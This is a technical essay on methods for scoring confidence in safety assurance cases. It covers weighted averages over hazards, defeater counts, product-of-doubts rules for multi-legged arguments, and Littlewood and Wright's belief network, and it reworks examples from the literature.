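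If learning that detection works would raise confidence in revision from 0.81 to 0.90, and learning that detection and revision both work would raise confidence in removal from 0.56 to 0.80, the chain would give 0.35 instead of 0.22. If only the three branch figures are known, the Fréchet bounds allow any combined confidence from 0 to 0.48.

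## Averaging over hazards and counting the doubts removed

The product rule and the sum of doubts treat subclaims as premises that must all hold, so a longer list gets a lower score. For arguments that divide a claim over hazards, components or operating conditions, Bloomfield and Rushby now recommend a weighted average. An average doesn't fall just because the list grows. But it can rise when somebody splits a well-supported claim, and it can hide a subclaim that has almost no support.

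### Where the weighted average comes from

Think of the next dangerous moment on the road, and suppose that exactly one of several cases will apply to it. Call the cases A₁ to Aₙ, and let C be a claim about that moment, such as "the car stays under control". The law of total probability states that

P(C) = P(A₁) × P(C | A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) × P(C | Aₙ).

The cases don't overlap and leave nothing out, so every scenario in which C is true belongs to exactly one of them. By the chain rule, the probability that a case arises and C is true is the probability of the case multiplied by the assessor's confidence in C if that case arises. Adding these products gives P(C), which is therefore an average of the assessor's confidence in C across the cases, weighted by their probabilities, which add up to 1.

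Bloomfield and Rushby work through an argument over two hazards. They attach 60 per cent of the risk to the first hazard alone, 30 per cent to the second alone, and 10 per cent to everything else, including both hazards together. Confidence is 90 per cent in the first case, 95 per cent in the second and 80 per cent in the third:

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.905.

A sideclaim states that the cases are disjoint and complete. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the weighted mean by the confidence in this sideclaim, here 0.99, to get 0.896. If all the weights are equal, the weighted mean becomes an ordinary mean, which they call the averaging case. For these three figures, the ordinary mean is 0.883 before it is multiplied by the confidence in the sideclaim.

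With proper weights, the formula passes the invariance test. Suppose an author splits the first case into dry roads, with weight 0.40, and wet roads, with weight 0.20. If confidence is 0.93 on dry roads and 0.84 on wet ones, the two parts contribute 0.372 and 0.168. They sum to 0.54, the same as the undivided case contributed. The 0.84 is lower than the original 0.90, but this doesn't break the rule that a part of a claim is at least as probable as the whole, because 0.84 is the confidence in the same claim under worse conditions.

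The law of total probability requires each weight to be the chance that its case arises. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a weight more broadly, as the fraction of the total concerns or risks (depending on the claim) that falls in that case. If an assessor gives a rare hazard extra weight because it kills more people, the result is closer to the share of expected harm that the design controls, which may be worth knowing but isn't the probability that the claim is true.

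### When every hazard needs controlling

The top claim of a safety case usually covers more than one moment. In the braking case, T requires the design to control both loss of braking (H1, confidence 0.95) and unwanted braking (H2, confidence 0.90). If 70 per cent of dangerous moments involve loss of braking and the rest involve unwanted braking, the assessor's confidence that the design controls whichever hazard arises next is the weighted average, 0.935. But confidence in T can be no higher than 0.90, the lower of the two confidences, because T requires control of both hazards.

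The probability that all the subclaims are true can't exceed the probability of the least likely one, but a weighted average of their probabilities is at least that high. The average therefore overstates the probability that all are true, unless the subclaims are equally probable and must be either all true or all false.

The average can be correct for the next hazard even when T is certainly false. Suppose the assessor learns that the factory fitted one faulty part, which is equally likely to have disabled the control for either hazard. Confidence is then 0.5 in H1 and 0.5 in H2, and the average, 0.5, is the correct probability that the car copes with the next hazard. But the probability that both controls work is zero, and T needs both to work even if the hazards arise years apart. Adding a third case for both hazards together wouldn't help, because that case covers only hazards that coincide.

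Bloomfield and Rushby themselves use the average where it doesn't fit. In one of their examples, the claim that some software is correct rests on three subclaims: the software passed its tests (97 per cent), its specification is correct (99 per cent), and the test oracle, which decides whether each test result is right, is correct (92 per cent). They average the three and get 96 per cent. The law of total probability averages over alternative situations, but this argument needs all three subclaims to hold together, and the probability of that is between 88 and 92 per cent. The software might be correct despite a bad oracle, so 96 per cent could still be a sensible degree of belief, but the law doesn't support it. They acknowledge that the calculation ignores the dependence between the subclaims, and they go on to model the example with a belief network.

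### Twenty-one hazards or three

Other methods had used averages long before, and Graydon and Holloway (2016) critiqued them in detail. Their paper, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five of the techniques used belief networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related ways of combining evidence, and one averaged ratings.

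Where they could, Graydon and Holloway reproduced a technique's own worked example, then looked for a variation that gave an implausible answer. They kept the original weights and rules where possible so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the technique. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve techniques. They could not test the other three this way, because two came without a worked example they could reproduce and the third had an example too unclear to vary sensibly.

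Three of the nine techniques were sensitive to how analysts divided the hazards. Graydon and Holloway argued that describing one dangerous state as two hazards should not substantially affect confidence, a requirement close to the invariance test.

Their main example uses a method by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues. An assessor gives each item of evidence three scores that add up to 1: sufficiency (how far it supports the claim), insufficiency (how far it counts against the claim) and uncertainty. The method combines hazards by taking a weighted average of each score. Ayoub and colleagues used equal weights in their own example.

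Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with 21 hazards. Formal proofs support the claims about the first twenty, each with a sufficiency of 0.800. A fault tree and tests give the last one 0.815. Then it turns out that somebody entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, and its sufficiency falls to 0.050. The average over all 21 is

(19 × 0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765.

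Next they merged hazards 1 to 19 into a single hazard with the same evidence and a sufficiency of 0.800. Three hazards remain, so the average should be

(0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 3 = 0.555.

The 2016 report instead gives 0.079, which comes from adding the three terms correctly and then dividing by 21. The same error affects the insufficiency score and, through it, the uncertainty.

| Score for the top claim | 21 hazards | 3 hazards, as printed | 3 hazards, recalculated |
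|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.765 | 0.079 | 0.555 |
| Insufficiency | 0.139 | 0.053 | 0.370 |
| Uncertainty | 0.096 | 0.868 | 0.075 |

The correction weakens one of Graydon and Holloway's conclusions. Ayoub and colleagues set no exact threshold for accepting an argument, but they rejected one because its uncertainty was very high relative to its sufficiency. Merging the hazards turns an acceptable argument into an unacceptable one on the printed figures. On the recalculated figures, uncertainty is low in both versions, so both would pass the same test. The merger still lowers sufficiency by 0.21, even though the system has not changed.

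A second example has the same form, and its arithmetic is correct. Shuichiro Yamamoto's method rates claims from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied) and averages the ratings. Graydon and Holloway took ten hazards, rated nine of them 2, and rated the last −1 because its only evidence was an engineer's opinion that it probably wasn't under control. The average is 1.70. Merging the nine well-controlled hazards into one lowers it to 0.50. Each average is then averaged with a rating of 2 for the claim that the analysts have found all significant hazards, which gives a top rating of 1.85 before the merge and 1.25 after it. When rounded to the nearest point on the scale, the top rating falls from "strongly satisfied" to "satisfied".

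The third technique, by Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski, multiplies beliefs in some kinds of argument, so adding hazards can lower confidence in safety. With twenty hazards, an assessor could have high confidence or better in the control of every one and still have very low confidence in safety. A developer could therefore get a better score by splitting well-controlled hazards if the method averages, or by merging hazards if it multiplies.

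Graydon and Holloway expected some defenders to say that these were corner cases and that the techniques were generally accurate. They answered that only empirical studies of typical analysts and typical arguments could show this. They also considered whether equal weights caused the problem. Every example they found with weights over hazards used equal ones, and the papers gave no other guidance on choosing weights.

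### Dividing the weight along with the claim

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the same criticism with a smaller example. Two subclaims have confidences of 95 and 50 per cent, which average 72.5 per cent. Replacing the first subclaim with ten smaller ones, each at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent.

They consider the example contrived because an author normally follows a natural division, which leaves little room for arbitrary choices, and because assessors will adjust their figures for the subclaims when an author does divide things differently. If a developer divides one test campaign into ten, each small campaign will justify less confidence than the whole, and confidence in the parent claim "will not change wildly but appropriately".

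The first reason isn't convincing, because a division can be natural without being the only natural one. Bloomfield and Rushby had to consider three cases in their argument over two hazards, and they mention that more might be needed, for example if a hazard recurs while the system is still dealing with its first occurrence. Averaging the two single-hazard cases with equal weights gives 0.925, and including the third gives 0.883. Both lists of cases are reasonable, although only the longer one is complete.

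The second reason is right about evidence but doesn't justify averaging. Suppose a clean test campaign raises an assessor's confidence in a claim from 50 to 95 per cent, which moves the odds from 1:1 to 19:1. If each tenth of the campaign is equally informative and adds to the others, each multiplies the odds by about 1.34, and one tenth alone would raise confidence to only 57 per cent. Averaging ten subclaims at 57 per cent with the one at 50 per cent gives about 57 per cent for the parent, down from 72.5 per cent, even though the developer has the same test results.

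Together, the ten small campaigns justify 95 per cent confidence in the claim they all support, but averaging treats them as ten separate, rather weak results instead of accumulating their evidence. For the parent to stay at 72.5 per cent, each small campaign would have to justify 74.75 per cent confidence, and the method does not ensure this.

Splitting a claim differs from splitting its evidence. If an assessor has 95 per cent confidence in H1 and the author splits it into speed bands, confidence in each band must be at least 95 per cent. With ten such bands and the unchanged subclaim at 50 per cent, the equal-weight average is therefore at least 90.9 per cent.

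A better reply was available, which is to divide the weight as well. The first subclaim originally had a weight of one half, so each of its ten parts should have a weight of one twentieth:

10 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725.

The law of total probability requires this, because listing ten speed bands doesn't make loss of braking more likely. The same correction works for the 21 hazards. If the merged hazard keeps its parts' combined weight of 19/21, sufficiency remains 0.765. So the distortion in these examples comes from weighting every listed item equally.

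Dividing the weight works fully only for the kind of claim the formula was derived for, a claim about the next dangerous moment, because the confidences for the separate speed bands must then average out to the confidence for all speeds. They need not do so when the claim is that the design works at every speed. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident in that claim might coherently give every band 99.5 per cent, which would raise the overall weighted average from 0.725 to 0.748 even with the weight divided.

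Equal weights also make the result depend on how the author groups the same leaves. The table shows this for three leaves with confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, where the author inserts an intermediate claim over two of them and averages at each level.

| Arrangement | Confidence in the top claim |
|---|---|
| All three directly under the top claim | 0.767 |
| The two leaves at 0.9 grouped first | 0.70 |
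| One leaf at 0.9 grouped with the leaf at 0.5 | 0.80 |

The product rule gives 0.405 for all three arrangements. Averages would also agree across the arrangements if each group carried the combined weight of its leaves, which is two thirds for a group of two. They no longer agree when an author resets the weights to be equal at each level.

Moving a claim between the subclaims and the sideclaim also changes the result. In the braking case, W states that the hazard list is complete and that controlling each hazard is enough. Suppose confidence in W falls to 0.50. As a sideclaim, it multiplies the average of H1 and H2, giving 0.46. As a third subclaim with equal weight, it is averaged with them, giving 0.78. Bloomfield and Rushby call the difference between sideclaims and subclaims methodological, but here it changes the result by 0.32. Their practice of putting completeness in the sideclaim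 is sensible, and it avoids the problem in Graydon and Holloway's belief-network example, where near-total disbelief in the hazard list barely mattered, but only if the author puts the doubt in the right place.

### One weak subclaim among many

Graydon and Holloway found that in six of the twelve techniques, good evidence for some claims hid missing or contrary evidence elsewhere, which they called masking. In the 21-hazard system, sufficiency was 0.801 before anyone noticed the faulty proof and 0.765 afterwards. In another version, the proof was fine but operating history showed hazard 21 occurring far more often than the safety limit allowed, and sufficiency was still 0.777. An assessor who looked only at the top figure would accept the system in both cases.

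A belief network by Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli, which calculates confidence in parent claims as weighted averages, gave a similar result. Their example was a pitot probe, which measures an aircraft's airspeed. Graydon and Holloway reconstructed the network with a quarter of the weight on the probe's reliability, then supposed that the probe was failing more often than the argument allowed. The most likely level of confidence in the main claim dropped only from "high" to "medium", even though the system could not work safely without the probe.

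With equal weights, one subclaim among *n* can lower an average by at most 1/*n*. In a list of 21, a subclaim that falls from complete confidence to none lowers the average by less than 0.05. A weak hazard matters less in a longer list of well-supported ones, so splitting can also hide a problem. Graydon and Holloway worried that analysts might use a healthy overall score to justify not investigating a failed test.

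Bloomfield and Rushby say these counterexamples do not affect their method, because Assurance 2.0 calculates confidence only after assessors have judged the argument logically sound. A subclaim with very low confidence would not count as true, so its parent and every claim above it would be unsupported, and the assessment would stop while the developers corrected the case. Assessors deal with contrary evidence even earlier, by treating it as a defeater.

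This answers the extreme examples well, because the faulty proof and the failing probe would both stop the assessment before anyone calculated an average. But all the protection comes from the earlier judgment, and the average still masks any weak subclaim that passes it. Suppose assessors accept a subclaim as true at 0.80. Nineteen subclaims at 0.99 and one at 0.80 average 0.98, while the probability that all twenty are true is at most 0.80.

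Bloomfield and Rushby accept that logical assessment cannot show that one claim is less certain than the others. They see this as a reason to add numbers, which can be used to find weakly supported subclaims. An assessor can find these from the figure beside each subclaim but not from the average at the top, so anyone who reports the average should also report the lowest-scoring subclaim.

### Counting the defeaters that remain

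Another way to measure confidence in a claim, which engineers call eliminative argumentation, is to list the reasons to doubt it and record how many the developers have removed. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) bases this approach on eliminative induction, a principle it traces to the philosopher Francis Bacon. Under this principle, confidence in a claim grows as people identify reasons to doubt it and show that those reasons don't apply.

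They distinguish three kinds of defeater, which are easiest to see with H1, the claim about loss of braking:

- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. A prototype lost its brakes during a winter trial.
- An undermining defeater attacks a premise. The sensors that recorded the track tests were badly calibrated.
- An undercutting defeater describes a way for the premises to be true and the claim false. Every track test took place with a fully charged battery.

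The resulting measure, which Goodenough and colleagues call Baconian probability, is the number of defeaters the assessors have eliminated out of the number they have identified. If they list four defeaters for H1 and eliminate three, the result is three out of four. Despite the name, this doesn't mean that H1 is 75 per cent likely to be true. The measure doesn't account for how serious each doubt was, or for doubts that nobody listed. Goodenough and colleagues accept that no list of defeaters is ever complete, just as no hazard analysis is certain to find every hazard, and they aim to identify as many as is reasonable and practicable.

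Written as a fraction, the count is an equal-weight average in which each eliminated defeater scores 1 and each remaining one scores 0. It therefore has the same weakness as the averages over hazards:

| Change to the list for H1 | Eliminated | Identified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| Split an eliminated defeater into five | 7 | 8 | 88% |
| Split the remaining defeater into five | 3 | 8 | 38% |
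| Write down a doubt the assessor had already allowed for | 3 | 5 | 60% |

None of these changes involves new evidence. A developer can raise the share by listing settled doubts separately, and a reviewer can lower it by describing an open problem in detail. Reporting only the number of doubts still open would remove the first effect but not the second. The share can also hide a serious problem, because a case with 20 of 21 defeaters eliminated scores 95 per cent even if the remaining one concerns the prototype that lost its brakes.

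Keeping the two counts separate helps a little, because seven out of eight looks different from seventy out of eighty. But a longer list may mean a more thorough search or just finer divisions, and software can't distinguish the two. fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* describes a tool that attaches such counts to the goals in a GSN diagram. Users enter the counts for the lowest goals, and the tool calculates the rest as weighted sums. In the example, the top goal has 15 of 29 defeaters ruled out. The tool uses an approach by Lian Duan and colleagues to convert these counts into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and a larger total means less uncertainty.

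Suppose somebody splits each of those 29 defeaters in two. The count becomes 30 out of 58, which is the same share. Graydon and Holloway reconstructed a version of the formulas that Duan and colleagues used in 2015. In those formulas, uncertainty is 1/(*n* + 1) for *n* defeaters if each eliminated defeater counts as one observation for the claim and each remaining one as an observation against it. Splitting the defeaters would therefore lower uncertainty from 0.033 to 0.017, as if the assessors had gathered twice as much evidence.

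Weighting the defeaters by probability avoids this. Bloomfield and Rushby define a concern as a specific scenario in which the parent claim is false, and they measure concerns by probability rather than number. If a doubt with probability 0.05 is split into five that don't overlap, their probabilities still add up to 0.05. The assessor also has to state the initial doubt, because removing three quarters of it leaves 0.10 if it was 0.40, but only 0.01 if it was 0.04. A bare count of the doubts removed would be three out of four in both cases.

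Weighted concerns are harder to add up when they overlap. The fault tree and the track tests for H1 might each remove half of the original doubt. If they remove different halves, no doubt remains, but if they remove the same half, the second piece of evidence adds nothing.

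## Several argument legs for one claim

In the braking case, H1 has two legs, the fault tree and the track tests, which together should justify more confidence than either alone. How much more depends on whether both legs could be wrong for the same reason. If a method doesn't account for this, an author can raise the score by presenting the same piece of evidence twice.

### Why engineers add a second leg

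For software, the two legs are usually proof and testing. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (2026) contrasts testing, which runs a program on sample inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, with proof, which analyses the program's text without running it. A proof can cover every input, but it shows only that the program matches its written specification. If the specification is wrong, tests can expose the error.

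In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) developed a model they had first presented in 2003 and gave examples from practice. The safety case for the reactor protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had one leg about the quality of the design process and another about the finished system. A British defence standard paired proof with statistical testing. A civil aviation rule called for an extensive main leg and a deliberately simple second leg to make up for the main leg's weaknesses. Sometimes the only difference between legs is that separate teams analyse the same evidence.

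The British nuclear regulator, ONR, still directs its inspectors to a "multi-legged procedure" for computer-based safety systems. According to Parkes (2022), in *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK*, the two legs are excellence in production, from specification to commissioning, and independent checks that use techniques not used in production.

Extra argument legs cost money. Bloomfield and Littlewood report that safety assurance for about 20,000 lines of code on the Paris RER railway took 100 person-years, so a developer would want to know whether a second leg adds more confidence than a longer test would.

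Using two argument legs resembles redundancy in engineering. In a "1-out-of-2" reactor protection system, either channel can shut down the reactor, so a dangerous failure requires both to fail. Similarly, an assessor who demands two legs accepts a false claim only if both legs wrongly support it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) report in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* that in the known experiments, software with diverse versions was more reliable on average than a single version. But engineers rarely believe that diverse channels fail independently, and Bloomfield and Littlewood thought the same caution should apply to arguments.

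### Doubtful assumptions and weak evidence

In Bloomfield and Littlewood's model, a leg can leave doubt even when everything has gone as planned, because the evidence may be too limited or the leg may rest on a false assumption.

In their example, a testing leg supports the claim that a protection system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. If the system handles 4,603 test demands without failure, an assessor can be 99 per cent confident in the claim, assuming that the demands are independent and represent those in real use. If the assessor is only 99 per cent sure of that assumption, doubt about the claim rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

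Let *e* be the doubt that the evidence leaves when the assumption is true, and let *p* be the probability that the assumption is false. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is false, so

doubt ≤ *p* + (1 − *p*) × *e*.

More testing reduces *e* but not *p*, so if *p* is 0.10, this formula can never give more than 90 per cent confidence. A second leg with a different assumption can help, because the claim may still have support when one assumption fails.

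For two testing legs with the same *e* and *p*, the result depends on *b*, the probability that both assumptions are false:

doubt ≤ *b* + (1 − *b*) × *e*.

With *e* and *p* both at 0.10, one leg gives 81 per cent. The table shows what two legs give.

| How the assumptions fail | *b* | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0.10 | 81% |
| Together more often than by chance | 0.05 | 85.5% |
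| Together as often as by chance | 0.01 | 89.1% |
| Together half as often as by chance | 0.005 | 89.55% |
| Never together | 0 | 90% |

Bloomfield and Littlewood introduce this formula for assumptions that cannot both be true. That condition contradicts their figures, because two assumptions that are each 90 per cent likely have at least an 80 per cent chance of both being true. The formula still holds if two sound legs give no more confidence than one, as they assume later in the paper. That assumption also explains why the values in the table go no higher than 90 per cent. If two sound legs made the claim certain instead, independent assumptions would give 97.2 per cent.

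Combining a testing leg with a proof gives more confidence. The proof establishes the claim with certainty unless its assumption fails, for example because the formal specification misstates what the engineers wanted. With the same figures, testing alone gives 81 per cent confidence, proof alone gives 90 per cent, and the two together give 98.1 per cent if their assumptions are independent. If the probability that both assumptions are false is 0.05, the combined figure falls to 94.5 per cent. If the assumptions always fail together, it is 90 per cent, the same as for the proof alone.

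Bloomfield and Littlewood think independence is an unreasonable default assumption. If the developers discover that their tests did not represent real use, this suggests that they don't understand the system's environment well, so an assessor should also trust their formal specification less. The same evidence can also affect both legs. A single test failure would refute a proof that the software has no faults, even if the other 6,635 demands were failure-free and the testing leg still supported the 1 in 1,000 claim at 99 per cent confidence.

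Overconfidence can persist despite separate checks. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite research showing that physicists were overconfident for more than a century about the accuracy of measured constants such as the speed of light, even though people around the world checked one another's work. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against pooling evidence without considering dependence and common causes of failure.

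Developers can try to choose legs whose assumptions are unlikely to fail together. But Bloomfield and Littlewood expect that each leg would then probably have to assume less, so it would need more evidence to reach the same confidence.

### The product of doubts

Let A mean that the fault tree establishes H1, and let B mean that the track tests do. The probability that at least one of them does is

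P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If A and B are independent, the last term is P(A) × P(B), and the doubts multiply:

doubt in the claim = doubt in A × doubt in B.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this the product of doubts and use it for legs that they consider diverse. In their example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that some software has no unreachable code, and static analysis (automatic examination of the program's text) gives 90 per cent. Multiplying the doubts, 0.05 and 0.10, gives a combined doubt of 0.005, or 99.5 per cent confidence.

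The rule gives 96.4 per cent confidence for Bloomfield and Littlewood's two testing legs, each at 81 per cent. That figure requires the legs' assumptions to fail independently. It also requires the doubts left by the evidence to multiply when both assumptions are true. Without this second condition, the model supports only 89.1 per cent.

If an assessor knows only the separate confidences, the Fréchet bounds for a disjunction apply. The probability that at least one leg succeeds is at least

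max(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ)

and at most

min(1, *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ).

Combined confidence in the claim is lowest when the weaker legs succeed only in scenarios where the strongest does too, and highest when the legs succeed in separate scenarios. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, two legs with 49 per cent confidence each could give a combined confidence anywhere from 49 to 98 per cent. Multiplying the two 51 per cent doubts gives a combined doubt of about 26 per cent, or 74 per cent confidence.

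### One leg counted many times

Suppose the track tests justify confidence of 0.90 in H1. The developer presents the test report as one leg and a certificate that only summarises the report as another. An assessor who reads either document alone has confidence of 0.90, but the product of doubts gives 0.99 for the two together and 0.999 if a third copy is added. The car and the tests have not changed, so the rule fails the invariance test.

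The inflation is larger for weak legs. The table uses a confidence of 0.10 for each leg, meaning the assessor thinks the leg will probably fail to establish the claim.

| Legs, each at 0.10 | Lowest possible | Product of doubts | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 1 |

Dividing a leg into parts that share one doubt makes the product of doubts too optimistic, whereas dividing a claim this way makes the product rule too pessimistic when the argument needs every subclaim. Two boxes at 0.90 under one claim give 0.81 if the claim needs both and 0.99 if either is enough.

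Independent evidence doesn't fully solve the problem, because a leg's figure may include the assessor's prior confidence. Suppose an assessor has 50 per cent confidence in H1 and reads ten irrelevant documents. Each document leaves confidence at 50 per cent, but combining them as ten legs at 50 per cent each gives 99.9 per cent. The same thing happens with useful evidence. In the earlier example, a test campaign raised confidence from 50 to 95 per cent, and one tenth of it justified 57 per cent. Treating the tenths as ten legs gives 99.98 per cent, although together they contain only the evidence that justified 95 per cent.

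Treating legs as removing concerns, as Bloomfield and Rushby do, would avoid the worst of this. If assessors scored a leg by the share of the initial doubt it removes, an irrelevant document would score zero. But Bloomfield and Rushby also define confidence as the probability that a claim is true, and the two measures agree only for an assessor who started with no confidence in the claim.

Using the confidence in the strongest leg as a lower bound for confidence in the claim avoids the inflation. The bound stays at 0.90 for the test report and its certificate, and at 0.10 for twenty legs at 0.10 each. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest this bound for cases where nobody can justify treating the legs as independent.

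The bound is cautious, however. It leaves out any support from a fault tree that would have caught mistakes in the track tests. Splitting one campaign into tenths also lowers it from 95 to 57 per cent, which is still a valid lower bound but much less useful. It therefore makes sense to assess evidence from the same campaign as one leg before looking for the best leg.

### When doubt about diversity lowers the score

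Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that legs may not be independent, and they put this doubt in a sideclaim. In the unreachable-code example, the sideclaim is that testing and static analysis are adequately diverse and independent. With 90 per cent confidence in the sideclaim, they multiply:

0.995 × 0.90 = 0.8955.

They report 89.5 per cent and comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. But testing alone gave 95 per cent, so adding static analysis lowered the score by more than five points, even though the analysis found nothing wrong. Under this formula, the second leg raises the score only if the assessor is more than about 95.5 per cent sure that the legs are diverse.

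The multiplication gives no credit at all to scenarios in which the sideclaim is false. But if testing and static analysis turn out to share a weakness, the assessor still has the testing. Suppose learning this would leave confidence from the stronger leg at 95 per cent. By the law of total probability, confidence in the claim is then

0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.9905,

or about 99 per cent. The 89.5 per cent is a valid lower bound if the other inputs are right, but a poor one. The best single leg already gives 95 per cent without any assumption about diversity.

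Multiplying would be right if the sideclaim covered something both legs needed, such as that testing and static analysis examined the version of the software that the developer will ship. If both examined the wrong version, neither would provide much evidence about the shipped one, and the assessor might have no other reason to believe the claim. An author should therefore keep such a condition separate from the claim of independence. If the shared condition fails, both legs lose their support, whereas if independence fails, the assessor loses only the extra confidence from combining them.

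### Littlewood and Wright's belief network

In the unreachable-code example, the lower score comes from the formula. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found that a second leg can also lower the confidence of an assessor who follows the rules of probability exactly.

They modelled a testing leg and a verification leg, which tries to prove that the system meets its specification. Their model is a belief network, a set of uncertain quantities with tables showing how each depends on others. It has six variables:

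| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z | Whether the specification is correct |
| O | Whether the test oracle, which judges the test results, is correct |
| S | The system's true probability of failure on demand (pfd) |
| V | Whether the system passes verification |
| T | Whether the tests show any failures |
| C | Whether the assessor accepts the claim |

The specification affects the oracle, the system and the verification result. The system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) affects the verification result and the test results, and the oracle also affects the test results. The assessor accepts the claim that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 if the system passes verification and the tests show no failures.

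Twelve parameters describe an assessor's beliefs and the amount of testing. Three give the probabilities that the specification and the oracle are correct, separately and together. Two give the chance that the system is perfect, one if the specification is correct and one if it is not. Four describe the likely failure rates of imperfect systems. Another two cover mistakes in verification when the specification is correct: failing a perfect system and passing an imperfect one. The last is the number of tests.

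Littlewood and Wright simplified the problem to derive formulas instead of only working through examples. They assumed that the tests perfectly represent real use. To be cautious, they also assumed that every system passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

In the example used to show the benefit of two legs, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12. Together they leave 0.045, a reduction of almost two thirds. Multiplying the two doubts would give about 0.014, less than a third of the model's figure.

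The example is more favourable than Littlewood and Wright intended. They describe a positive covariance of 0.075 between the correctness of the specification and that of the oracle, which would mean that the two tend to be right or wrong together, but the probabilities they print have a covariance of −0.075. Under those probabilities, the oracle has a 71 per cent chance of being correct if the specification is wrong and a 38 per cent chance if the specification is right.

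The formula reproduces the published doubts from the printed probabilities, so those doubts include the effect of the negative association. If the covariance is made positive and nothing else changes, the doubt is 0.12 with verification alone, 0.13 with testing alone and 0.091 with both. Adding testing then removes only about a quarter of the doubt left by verification.

### How good news can lower confidence

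Another of Littlewood and Wright's examples shows how much this association matters. The specification and the oracle each have an 80 per cent chance of being correct. When the specification is correct, verification rejects 10 per cent of perfect systems and accepts 10 per cent of imperfect ones. The testing leg consists of 4,602 tests without a failure. The assessor's doubt about the claim is 0.21 before any evidence, and verification alone lowers it to 0.12.

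The table varies only the chance that a wrong specification comes with a wrong oracle. The 50 per cent row is from Littlewood and Wright, and the other rows use their formula with different values.

| Chance that the oracle is wrong if the specification is wrong | Doubt after testing alone | Doubt after testing and verification |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 0.066 | 0.032 |
| 50% | 0.074 | 0.062 |
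| 80% | 0.083 | 0.088 |
| 100% | 0.088 | 0.104 |

Above about 70 per cent, adding a successful verification to successful tests increases doubt, even though each leg reduces doubt on its own. Multiplying the legs' doubts together gives about 0.01 in every row.

The bottom row shows why if we start with 1,000 equally likely scenarios before any evidence arrives. The tests show no failures in 671 of them, and in 59 of those the system is too unreliable to meet the claim. Doubt is therefore 59/671, or 0.088. Verification then rules out another 104 scenarios, but all 59 bad ones remain, to the nearest whole number, because almost all of them involve a wrong specification, against which every system passes verification.

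The 104 scenarios that verification removes have a correct specification and a system that meets the claim. In these scenarios, verification either wrongly fails a perfect system or detects a fault too rare to push the pfd above 1 in 1,000. The bad scenarios now make up 59 of 567, so doubt has risen to 0.104.

Littlewood and Wright suggest that such a strong association may be implausible. It seems more plausible when testers derive the oracle from the specification, because mistakes in one will often carry over to the other. In a similar network, Bloomfield and Rushby give the oracle only a 2 per cent chance of being correct when the specification is wrong, although they say they made up their figures.

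Littlewood and Wright also searched for more extreme cases. In one, confidence in the claim starts at 0.8001. Verification alone raises it to 0.9659, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone raise it to 0.999627. With both legs, confidence is 0.9671. Adding verification to the tests therefore increases doubt more than eightyfold, from about 0.0004 to 0.033.

They explain that a long run without failures makes the assessor more suspicious of the oracle and therefore of the specification, which weakens the verification leg. Judging by their figures, this seems to be only a small part of the explanation. The tests raise the probability of a wrong specification only from 0.034 to 0.042 per cent, and passing verification then raises it to 3.7 per cent.

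The assessor in this example thinks that fewer than 1 in 100 systems built to a correct specification would be perfect, and that verification would almost never pass an imperfect one. A pass is therefore unlikely if the specification is correct, but certain if it is wrong. Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold all these beliefs, such as near-certainty from the start that the specification is correct. They leave open whether the effect occurs in practice.

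Tests alone can also lower confidence. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, 17,921 failure-free tests reduce confidence from 0.996 to 0.668, because a broken oracle becomes a more likely explanation for the results. However, they found no case in which adding tests to a verification leg lowered confidence when each leg alone raised it, and they conjecture that their model rules this out. In one case, adding the tests raised confidence only from 0.67018 to 0.67025, although without the verification they would have raised it from 0.591 to 0.708.

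They prove that failure-free tests can't lower confidence in the stronger claim that the system never fails. In their model, a perfect system always passes the tests, so passing them never rules out a scenario in which that claim is true.

The comparison with redundant channels fails here because a 1-out-of-2 system is always at least as reliable as its better channel, whereas Littlewood and Wright's two legs can give less confidence than testing alone. Littlewood and Wright also found no standard way to build a two-leg model from two one-leg models, because someone still has to work out how the legs depend on each other.

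Before using the best single leg as a lower bound, an assessor must reassess that leg in light of the evidence from the other legs. In the extreme example, the better leg, testing, gives a confidence of 0.9996 alone, but both legs together give only 0.967. This doesn't contradict the Fréchet bounds, which require every figure to come from the same state of knowledge. The 0.9996 was based on the tests alone, before the verification result raised new doubt about the specification.

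## Choosing a rule for a given decomposition

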